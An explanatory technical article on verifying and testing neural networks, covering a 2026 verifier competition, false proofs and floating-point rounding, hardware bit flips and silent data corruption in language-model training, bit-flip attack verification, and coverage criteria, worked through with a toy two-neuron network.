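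Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with such a method and tested each on 10,000 images. He used the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. At a distance of 2/255, each colour value of each pixel can change by up to two of its 256 brightness levels.

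| Images and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

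Even with training designed to make robustness provable, about a third of CIFAR-10 images have no guarantee against changes that people could barely see. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, the share is nearly two thirds.

The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. The verifier proved that the first network labels 66.04 per cent of the images correctly and robustly, and it timed out on another 6.58 per cent. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. The range for the wide network is 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, so that network might be more robust than the first and have a lower proven score only because it is harder to verify.

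### The 2026 competition

The competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can currently do. Its main track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines, and each team chose from three machine types that cost the same. Every problem had a time limit. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

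α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 problems, and PyRAT third with 1,813.6 points and 2,679 problems.

Vibecheck is a verification tool written by an AI. Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University built it over two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known techniques, including linear bounds, adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. In its first competition, it beat tools that research groups had developed for years and was one of only five tools with no answers marked incorrect.

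Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It tries PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them works. It settled 46 per cent of the problems, which suggests that many of them are now easy. Most of its successes were counterexamples, though. It proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and the main technique it lacks is branch and bound.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, though some of those properties are easier to prove because they allow changes to only a single pixel. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign networks, each with fewer than 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of these properties, and no tool settled the other nine. The number of parameters is therefore a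 poor guide to difficulty. The number of ReLUs that are unstable in the chosen region matters more, and it depends on how the network was trained and how large the region is.

The scores also depend on who sets the problems. Participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include in the main track. The winning team, α,β-CROWN, had proposed seven of the 24, including one on the stability of a learned controller, and this may have favoured its tool. But for several of its image benchmarks, the team removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify, so those results understate how many ordinary images the tools can verify.

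### When "proved" is wrong

A false proof is worse than no proof, and the competition can miss one if no other tool finds a counterexample. On its vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have had a better method for these networks, or it may have had a bug. The benchmark can't show which, because its designers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeds, and nobody knows the right answers for the rest. ACT received full marks on this benchmark, but elsewhere in the competition ten of its results were marked as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

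One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The competition's SoundnessBench does this by hiding counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, lost points on 8 of the 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN lost points on one. Another benchmark turns 100 logical formulas into networks, half of which have a counterexample by construction. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on these, although it relies on a well-tested library for its bounds.

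Troxell and colleagues build networks that are robust by construction but hard to verify. One of their designs starts with a layer that computes t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) for each input x. This equals the constant t whenever x lies between a and b. If that range includes the whole box, everything after the first layer is constant too, however large and complicated the rest of the network is. Another design pairs unstable neurons so that at least one in each pair is positive for any given input. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately misses this, for the same reason that interval arithmetic fails on N. Tests with these networks revealed one bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

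Rounding can also stop a correct proof from applying to the deployed program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but with 32-bit floating-point numbers it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. Rounding errors also depend on the order of additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

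Rounding doesn't matter for N with e = 0.45, because the proved minimum of 0.1 is far larger than any rounding error in a few additions. It would matter if e were so close to 0.5 that the minimum was about a hundred-millionth. Manino and colleagues warn that in real networks the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many published proofs. An attacker who knows about rounding could look for cases where it invalidates a proof.

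The direct solution is to verify the code itself, with tools that track every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one for 3 per cent, and no answer for the rest. So networks of useful size still have to be verified with other tools, many of which ignore rounding.

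The competition's stricter rules for counterexamples, described in the first section, deal with only part of this problem. They stop a tool from refuting a true property with an input slightly outside the box, but they don't address false proofs.

Checkable proofs would let people confirm a verifier's result without trusting its code. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers contain more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. Branch and bound already produces most of what a checkable proof needs. For N with e = 0.45, the proof would list the two cases with their bounds, 0.1 and 0.6. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole box and that each bound is correct. It doesn't have to search, so it can be short enough for people to inspect thoroughly. This matters even more for a tool like Vibecheck, whose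 code was written by an AI. But a checker that works with real numbers still doesn't account for rounding.

### Transformers and language models

Proofs for transformers, the networks behind language models, are at a much earlier stage. Linear bounds suit ReLU networks because each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. They approximate a transformer's attention mechanism poorly because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division.

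As a result, the vision transformers in the competition were tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had also replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks labelled only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allowed each colour value to change by a single brightness level.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a verifier must store large tables of coefficients along with the weights, normally on a single graphics processor. They reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent by spreading the weights over two processors, without changing the bounds. Modern language models are still thousands of times larger than the networks that verifiers handle well.

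It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text, since no word is 0.01 away from another. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a small classifier that takes a language model's numerical output as its input. The classifier decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The benchmark's designers take such a question and generate variants with typing errors, different words or a different phrasing. The language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers compute the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

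α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases. They proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662. So the classifier failed in most cases, even though its training was meant to make it robust on exactly these boxes. The failures may be less serious than they look, because a point in the box need not correspond to any actual sentence. The proofs are also weaker than they look. A new way of phrasing the question can fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers is not part of what the tools verified. The part they did verify has about 4,000 parameters.

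A few researchers work on language models directly. The NeuralSAT team has proposed ZonoGPT, a method for large models of the GPT type. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The proofs concern whether a finding about the attention mechanism in the first layers, made on one input, also holds for all inputs close to it. In the second layer, for inputs within a distance of 0.001, the paper's new method proved 47.9 per cent of 480 such statements, while CROWN proved 0.2 per cent. In the first layer, CROWN did worse than plain interval arithmetic, although it does better on small models. The proofs cover how one part of GPT-2 distributes its attention and do not guarantee anything about the text GPT-2 writes.

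## Does the network still work when hardware or software fails?

The proofs in the previous section assume that the network's weights stay fixed and that the computer does its arithmetic correctly. But memory chips sometimes corrupt the values they store, and processors occasionally return wrong results. Research on failure resilience deals with these cases.

Robustness to input changes does not protect against hardware or software failures. At the reference input (1, 0.5), the two neurons of N output 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose a defect forces the first one to zero. The same input now gives a network output of −0.5 instead of 1, so the network rejects it. The proof that N accepts every input within 0.45 of (1, 0.5) is still correct for the original network, but the computer is no longer running that network.

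### From a flipped bit to a wrong decision

Engineers describe such events as a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect or disturbance, such as a high-energy particle striking a memory cell and turning a stored 0 into a 1. An error is the wrong internal value that results, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system. Many faults never cause a failure, because later calculations cancel the error or don't use the wrong value. Engineers call a fault a soft error if it does no lasting damage to the hardware, as with most particle strikes.

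Much depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary values it means:

±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a number by at most about a ten-millionth of its size. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent by 128, which multiplies or divides the number by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Most numbers inside a trained network are close to zero and have a 0 in that bit, so the flip makes them enormous. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced a flip that turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. The huge value carried through later steps and led the language model to produce the wrong output.

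The first neuron of N multiplies x1 by a weight of 1. This is what happens at (1, 0.5) if one of the weight's 32 bits flips:

| Flipped bit | New weight | Output of N | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 23 fraction bits | 1.0000001 to 1.5 | 1.0000001 to 1.5 | Accepts |
| Any of the five lowest exponent bits | 0.000015 to 0.5 | 0.000015 to 0.5 | Accepts |
| Either of the next two exponent bits | Less than a billionth | 0, after rounding | Rejects |
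| Highest exponent bit | Infinity | Infinity | Accepts |
| Sign bit | −1 | −0.5 | Rejects |

The sign flip is one cause of the defect described above, since it makes the first sum negative and the ReLU turns that sum into zero. The infinite weight gives the right decision only by chance, because it makes N accept every input with a positive x1, including (1, −0.1), which N should reject.

### Fault injection

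Soft errors are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. The table above is a small example. The fault model, meaning the kind of fault to imitate, is a single flipped bit, and the injection site is one stored weight. Each of the 32 trials flips a different bit. The two outcome classes are that N makes the same decision as before or a different one. N's decision changed in three trials, which count as failures. Larger networks have too many sites to try them all, so researchers pick sites at random and estimate the failure rate.

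In an influential early study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) examined accelerators, which are chips designed to run neural networks. They simulated four image classifiers and flipped one bit per run, with 3,000 random faults for each type of latch, a small circuit that holds a bit between steps of a calculation. They counted a failure whenever the top label changed, for example from truck to bird.

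For the classifier AlexNet, 0.38 per cent of faults changed the label when the chip used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The rate was 7.19 per cent with a 32-bit fixed-point format that allowed very large values, and up to 240 times lower with a 32-bit fixed-point format that had a narrower range. A chip designer can therefore prevent many failures by choosing a number format that can't represent values much larger than the network needs.

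These percentages give the chance of failure once a fault has occurred. To get failures per hour, Li and colleagues used this formula for each component and added up the results:

failure rate = raw fault rate × size of the component × probability that a fault causes a failure

Li and colleagues estimated a raw fault rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. At that rate, if a memory holds 10 megabits and 1 per cent of its faults cause a failure, its failure rate is about 2 FIT. The strictest level of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows less than 10 FIT for the whole chip. Li and colleagues calculated that Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, could exceed this limit by orders of magnitude without protection.

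Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) look back on this work in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* and collect estimates from later studies of image and driving networks. In those studies, about 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of injected faults affected the output. The studies used different fault models, so the estimates are only roughly comparable, but most faults appear not to affect these networks' output.

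Two studies from 2026 injected faults into language models. In one, Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the individual instructions that a graphics processor executes. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and ran each one 4,000 times with one to eight faults. A fault is masked if the output stays the same, causes silent data corruption if any word or word fragment changes without a warning, and otherwise crashes the program. On average, 21.7 per cent of runs with one fault ended in corruption or a crash, compared with 85.6 per cent of runs with eight.

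Silent corruption came mainly from flips in the highest exponent bit. These corrupted the output in 23.4 per cent of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent for Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1 per cent for flips in the low bits. Crashes were spread more evenly across the bits because many instructions compute memory addresses, and even a small change to an address can make it invalid. A crash is usually easier to deal with than a wrong answer because the failure is visible.

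In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, injecting a fault at ten random places for each question. Averaged over the models, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent when the fault occurred while the model was producing its first word. On a programming test, accuracy fell from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent in the worst case. In multiple-choice tasks, faults during later words had almost no effect because the model had already given its answer. Every run had a fault, so the average loss in normal use would be much smaller. The study flipped bits only in weights and intermediate results, so it could not observe crashes caused by bad addresses.

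Both studies used single-bit flips, which may poorly imitate broken hardware. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used over three million hours of simulator time to simulate permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. Fewer than 40 per cent of the resulting bit-flip events involved only one bit. Infinite or undefined values, which are easy to spot, made up 1.01 per cent of silent corruptions. Huang, Di and Li also tried flipping two bits in the same weight. For one model, average accuracy was 61.9 per cent with two flips and 64.0 per cent with one. Two-bit flips in a single weight still cover only a small part of what a defective chip can do.

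Fault injection also works on complete software systems. Zhang and Li describe a study of openpilot, an open-source driving program, in which researchers used a hazard analysis to find unsafe situations and then injected faults that could lead to them. This required testing far fewer faults than a random search would have.

### Protections and their costs

Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test such a product without repeating it. Let each row of a matrix A be an input, and let W hold the weights of a layer. Then:

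(sum of the rows of A) × W = sum of the rows of AW

For N, the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.1) add up to (2, 0.4), and multiplying this sum by the hidden weights gives (2.4, 1.6). Multiplying each input separately gives (1.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 1.1), which also add up to (2.4, 1.6). If a fault turns the 1.5 into 0, that second total becomes (0.9, 1.6), and the mismatch reveals the fault.

This check does not catch a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both sides of the equation use it. If the weight from the table is −1 instead of 1, both totals are (−1.6, 1.6). To detect that, the system needs a checksum of the weights computed before the fault. Rounding also makes the two totals differ slightly even when the hardware works correctly, so the check has to allow a small difference and can miss small errors.

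Huang, Di and Li checked only some layers to reduce computation. They had found that an error does less harm in a layer that outputs more numbers than it receives, so they left those layers unprotected. The checks covered about a third of the matrix multiplication and prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss. They estimated the added computation by counting arithmetic operations but did not measure how much the checks slow a model down. They also point out that memory access often limits how fast language models run, and that checksums require more of it.

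Engineers can also record the lowest and highest values in each layer during normal operation, add a margin, and treat anything outside that range as an error. Li and colleagues' version detected about 92 per cent of the faults that would have changed the top label. Their later tool, Ranger, forces values back into the range instead of repeating the calculation. In tests on eight networks, it improved resilience by a factor of 3 to 50 with no loss of accuracy and almost no slowdown.

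Range limits work because the most harmful bit flips usually produce huge values. They miss errors that stay within the normal range. On the smaller box from the first section, the neurons of N output values between 0 and 2.1, so a limit on the layer would catch an infinite value but not a first neuron stuck at zero.

Some protections make the network slightly less accurate when there is no fault. Huang, Di and Li replaced 16-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers in one vulnerable kind of layer. On a set of science questions, this raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.0 per cent in runs with a fault, but lowered it from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent in runs without one. Since faults are rare, average accuracy would fall. Another of their methods produces the first word twice and starts again if the two results differ. It detected 82 per cent of harmful faults and increased the time to the first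 word by 3.4 per cent.

Hardware designers can also build circuits that resist faults, but these take up more space on the chip. Li and colleagues report that tripling a latch reduces its fault rate by a factor of a million and makes it 3.5 times as large. A smaller design reduces the rate by a factor of 6.3 and adds 15 per cent to the latch's area. Selective hardening uses the larger designs only for the bits that matter most. Li and colleagues combined three designs in this way and reduced the failure rate of the latches by a factor of 100, with about 20 per cent more latch area.

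The tool BinFI looks for critical bits, those that cause harm when flipped, without testing every bit. In many network calculations, a larger change to a value does at least as much harm as a smaller one, so if flipping one bit is harmless, flipping a less significant bit is probably harmless too. BinFI therefore searches for the boundary between harmless and critical bits. In tests, it found 99.56 per cent of the critical bits.

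### Why copies fail together

Redundancy means having spare components that do the same job. A common arrangement is to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently in 1 per cent of cases, at least two fail together in about 0.03 per cent of cases.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a broken camera or a bug in a shared software library. The system then fails in about 0.12 per cent of cases, four times as often as with independent failures. Adding more copies can't bring this below 0.1 per cent, because the shared cause makes every copy fail at once, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

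Identical copies of a neural network protect well against random bit flips, since the same bit is unlikely to flip in two of them. But they don't protect against mistakes the network has learned, because if the network wrongly rejects an input, every copy rejects it too. Training the copies separately only partly helps, since networks trained on similar data for the same task tend to learn similar mistakes. Zhang and Li cite experiments by Szegedy and colleagues in which the same small change to an image fooled networks with different training settings.

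One response is to make the copies different. One study that Zhang and Li group under failure resilience varied the training data, network parameters and classification method. This can make shared mistakes less likely, but all the networks may still receive the same faulty sensor reading. Zhang and Li found no method in their sample that could identify common-cause failures or defend against them.

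A single network can also contain redundancy. Vialatte and colleagues showed that larger networks can compensate for faulty calculations. In N, for example, we could replace the first neuron with two copies, each with half the original's influence on the output. The output at (1, 0.5) would still be 1. If one copy were stuck at zero, the output would fall to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and N would still accept.

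### Silent corruption in large training runs

The best evidence about real hardware comes from companies that train large language models. They use thousands of processors for weeks, so even rare defects show up. Meta (2025) reports that silent data corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, far more than cosmic rays would explain. At that rate, a run with 16,000 processors would include about 16 affected ones. The errors may occur only with certain data, voltages or temperatures, and some devices start to fail after months of use. A test before installation can therefore miss them, and Meta repeats its tests throughout a device's life.

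*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two published rates. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 processors, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the unexpected ones, in a newer Meta job on about 32,000 processors. That category is broader than silent corruption, but all these figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed. The problem affects more than one manufacturer's processors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta had to solve when it began training on AMD processors.

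To study how such hardware affects a model, Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They made the calculations fully repeatable, so any difference had to come from a defect. On the worst machine, nearly 3 per cent of the numbers in one part of the calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in the same test.

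At each training step, the error in the gradient, which determines how the weights change, was small, at most about 5 per cent of the gradient's size. During initial training, the weights on defective machines gradually drifted away from those on healthy machines, but the loss, the usual measure of progress, looked much the same on both. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is working. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on the defective machines, most performed about as well as models fine-tuned on a healthy one, but the loss suddenly jumped on some machines, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

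Repeatable training also helps companies find defective machines. Meta's engineers run the same training steps with the same data on each suspect machine and compare the resulting weights. Google used repeatable training to replay steps after a suspected corruption, according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*. Replaying on the same machine is less reliable if the defect is permanent, since the machine may repeat the mistake.

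Checks during training catch only some of the errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) presents a method that combines two checks, one of which recalculates part of the attention mechanism. In tests with injected faults, it detected 71 per cent of the corruptions in one small language model and 63 per cent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It detected about 42 per cent of corruptions that affected ten numbers, but more than three quarters of those that affected 100,000.

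Missing small errors may be acceptable if they act like harmless noise. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore look only for weight updates that could do damage, and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But it does not address the slow drift that Ma and colleagues observed, and these experiments don't show whether that drift matters for a model's behaviour.

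### Proofs about corrupted weights

Attackers can also cause bit flips deliberately, for example by exploiting electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. Average failure rates from random fault injection are of little use in assessing this threat, because an attacker can choose the most damaging bit. A proof that the network tolerates every possible flip would cover the attacker's choice too.

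Such proofs can use the same methods as robustness proofs, with the weights varying as well as the inputs or instead of them. Fix the input of N at (1, 0.5), and let each of the four hidden weights be wrong by up to d. The first sum is then at least 1.5 − 1.5d, and the second is at most 0.5 + 1.5d. As long as d is less than 1, this gives:

output ≥ 1 − 3d

So N accepts whenever d is less than a third. Interval arithmetic gives the exact answer here, unlike in the previous section, because the two neurons have separate weights and can both reach their worst-case values at the same time. But a proof for small changes doesn't cover the sign flip, which changes a weight by 2.

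Bit flips are easier to handle in a quantized network, which stores its weights as small integers. With four bits, N can store a weight of 1 as the integer 7 and divide by 7 when using it. In binary, 7 is 0111, and a single flip turns it into 6, 5, 3 or −1. The weight can therefore become 6/7, 5/7, 3/7 or −1/7, but never infinity. If the flip is in the first neuron's weight for x1, the output at (1, 0.5) equals the new weight, so N rejects only when the weight becomes −1/7. None of the 12 possible flips in the other three hidden weights makes N reject this input, so an engineer concerned only with this input and these four weights would need to protect just one bit.

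*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this analysis in a tool called BFAVerifier. For each weight, the tool groups the values that a flip could produce into a positive and a negative range, then computes linear bounds on the output for each range. In the example, the positive range from 3/7 to 6/7 is safe, but the negative value −1/7 is not. If a range is too wide for a proof, the tool splits it. If that also fails, it encodes the question as an exact optimisation problem. For ReLU networks, the method is sound and complete, though it can run out of time.

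On 8-bit networks that recognise handwritten digits, computing these bounds for many bit flips at once took about 15 hours of processor time, compared with 488 hours for checking each flip separately.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 8-bit versions of retrained ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They chose 55 pairs of a network and a safety property that held without faults. For each pair, they allowed one, two or four flipped bits in any single parameter, which made 165 problems. The tool proved that the property still held in 14 problems, found a fault that broke it in 133, and ran out of time in 18. For every property, however, it showed that at least 98 per cent of the parameters were safe, which makes it practical to protect only the rest.

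The proofs cover changes to one parameter at a time, so they don't apply when several weights are corrupted. They also don't cover ordinary floating-point weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that verifying those against bit flips makes little sense, because flipping a bit in the exponent can almost always break the network.

### Networks that predict their own failure

A different approach is to have the system predict its own failures. In the study by Daftry and colleagues, a flying robot uses a neural network to turn camera images into flight decisions. A second component takes the features that the network computes from an image and predicts whether the decision will fail. The robot can then discard the decision, but it still needs a safe alternative, such as switching to a backup controller.

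This work mostly deals with images that are too difficult for the network, not with broken hardware, so it is debatable whether it belongs under failure resilience or robustness. Zhang and Li note that the flight tests had no independent way to determine the correct behaviour. That makes it hard to know how many failures the predictor missed.

Sharing features saves computation, but it also creates a common cause of failure. If the first neuron of N is stuck at zero, the two neurons output 0 and 0.5 at the reference input. A healthy N produces the same values at (0, −0.5), where rejection is correct. A predictor that receives only these two values cannot distinguish the broken network from a healthy one with a different input.

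## When has a neural network been tested enough?

Most networks in use are too large for the proofs described so far, so their makers rely on tests. No set of tests can include every input, so testers need a rule for when to stop.

Programmers of ordinary software often use a coverage criterion, which is a list of targets for the tests to reach. The score is simple:

coverage = targets reached by at least one test / all targets

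The targets of code coverage are the lines of the program, because a test can't find a bug in a line it doesn't run. This works poorly for networks, because their behaviour depends on the weights rather than on which lines run. For example, a program for the two-neuron network N computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) and runs every line for every input, so the single test (1, 0.5) gives full code coverage.

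N can also show whether better criteria exist. Suppose, as in the first section, that N must accept every input within 0.6 of (1, 0.5). N fails this specification because it wrongly rejects (1, −0.1), so a good criterion should lead a tester to that input or one like it. Suppose also that N correctly rejects inputs far from this box, such as (0, −1) and (2, −1).

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced the first coverage criterion for neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). They replaced lines of code with neurons:

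neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

The simplest version of neuron coverage is the percentage of a network's neurons that the tests activate, counting a neuron as activated if its output is above zero. Unlike code coverage, this score varies between networks. The 10,000 handwritten-digit images in the MNIST test set activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

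The test (1, 0.5) activates both neurons of N, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent after one test. The failing input (1, −0.1) activates the same two neurons, so a tester who stops at full coverage has no reason to try it.

A stricter criterion would require tests to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons. Only two combinations occur in the box, since either both neurons are active or only the first is. The tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) cover both, and N passes them despite its fault. This criterion would also be impractical for real networks, since the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

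The coverage score also depends on details of the definition. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rescales the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1 before counting which neurons are activated. For the input (1, 0.5), this turns the outputs 1.5 and 0.5 into 1 and 0. The second neuron no longer counts as activated, so the coverage of N falls to 50 per cent.

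DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, uses more of the information in each neuron's output. The tester first records the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give exact rules for the main criteria:

| Criterion | Targets | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
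| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal slices of every neuron's training range | k × neurons |
| Boundary coverage | For every neuron, one output above its training range and one below | 2 × neurons |
| Strong activation coverage | For every neuron, one output above its training range | neurons |
| Top-k coverage | For every neuron, one test that puts it among the k largest in its layer | neurons |

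Suppose the training data for N filled the smaller box from the first section, within 0.3 of (1, 0.5). The first neuron then ranges from 0.9 to 2.1 and the second from 0 to 1.1. The failing input gives 0.9 and 1.1. Neither value is outside its range, so the input does not count as unusual under the boundary criteria.

Multisection coverage does no better. The test (0.7, 0.2) gives the first neuron the same value as the failing input does, 0.9, and the test (1.3, 0.2) does the same for the second neuron, with 1.1. N passes both tests, and afterwards the failing input reaches no new slice, however large k is, because only the combination of values is new. Criteria that treat neurons separately miss this combination for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, which is that both ignore how the neurons' values are related.

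Top-1 coverage comes closer. N rejects an input when the second neuron's output is at least as large as the first's, so inside the box only a failing input can make the second neuron the largest. But the second neuron is also the largest at (0, −1), an input outside the box that N correctly rejects. A tester who tries that input meets the coverage target and has no reason to look further.

### Pairs of neurons and surprising inputs

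Aircraft software of the highest criticality has to meet a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program acts when "(A or B) and C" is true. The tests must show that A, B and C can each change the decision while the other two stay fixed. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | act |
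| false | false | true | don't act |
| false | true | true | act |
| false | true | false | don't act |

The first two rows differ only in A, the middle two only in B, and the last two only in C.

In 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted this idea to networks by using neurons in one layer as the conditions and neurons in the next layer as the decisions. Huang and colleagues give the exact rule for their basic version, sign-sign coverage. Two tests cover a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next, if:

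- neuron i is active in one test and inactive in the other
- every other neuron in i's layer stays active or stays inactive
- neuron j also switches between active and inactive

Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a change in value that the user considers large enough.

We can treat accepting and rejecting as the two states of N's output. Going from test (1, 0.5) to test (0, −1) switches only the first neuron and changes the decision. Going from (0.5, 1) to (2, −1) does the same for the second neuron. These four tests give full sign-sign coverage, but N gets all of them right, so they miss the fault. The criterion also takes a lot of work to satisfy, because there are a million pairs between two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each.

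Surprise adequacy considers a whole layer at once and compares each test with the training data. Let a(x) be the list of outputs in a chosen layer for input x, and let t₁ to tₙ be the training inputs. One version of the score is:

surprise(x) = −log( (1/n) · Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(tᵢ)) )

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists are equal, so the score is high when few training inputs produced a similar list. To turn the scores into a coverage criterion, the tester divides the range from 0 to a chosen maximum into segments and counts how many segments the tests reach. A good set of tests then includes inputs ranging from familiar to very unusual.

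Another version uses the distances between lists. The failing input gives the list (0.9, 1.1), and the nearest list from the training data is (1.2, 0.8), at a distance of 0.42. So this input stands out even though neither of its values does. But the input (1, 1.1) is almost as unusual, at a distance of 0.35, and N correctly accepts it. Surprise can help testers choose inputs, but they still have to check whether the network's answers are right.

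### Finding the right answer

People can label thousands of test images, but not the millions of new ones a tool can generate. Two other ways to check the results are common.

Metamorphic testing checks outputs against a rule about how they should respond to a known change in the input, so testers don't need to know the correct output. DeepTest, a tool for self-driving cars, alters images of a road and checks whether the network still predicts roughly the same steering angle. DeepRoad makes the same check after using a generative network to add rain or snow to the scene.

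The rule for N could be that moving between inputs inside the box must not change the decision. Moving from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.1) does change it, which reveals the fault. A rule that doubling both input numbers must not change the decision would be less useful, because N always satisfies it. For example, N rejects both (1, −0.1) and (2, −0.2), so comparing them does not reveal the fault.

The rule may also be wrong. A good driver might steer slightly differently in snow, so testers have to allow some difference. If they allow too little, they get false alarms, and if they allow too much, they miss real mistakes.

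Differential testing compares several networks built for the same task. DeepXplore starts with an image that belongs to class c and picks one network to fool. It then changes the image to increase this quantity:

(other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ · (chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ · (output of an inactive neuron)

The first two terms make the chosen network disagree with the others, and the third raises neuron coverage. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The tool changes only the brightness or adds black rectangles, to keep the images recognisable.

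For N, we could use a second network that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5 · ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, −0.1), it outputs 0.35, so it accepts while N rejects. This disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Here the second network is right, and it accepts everything in the box.

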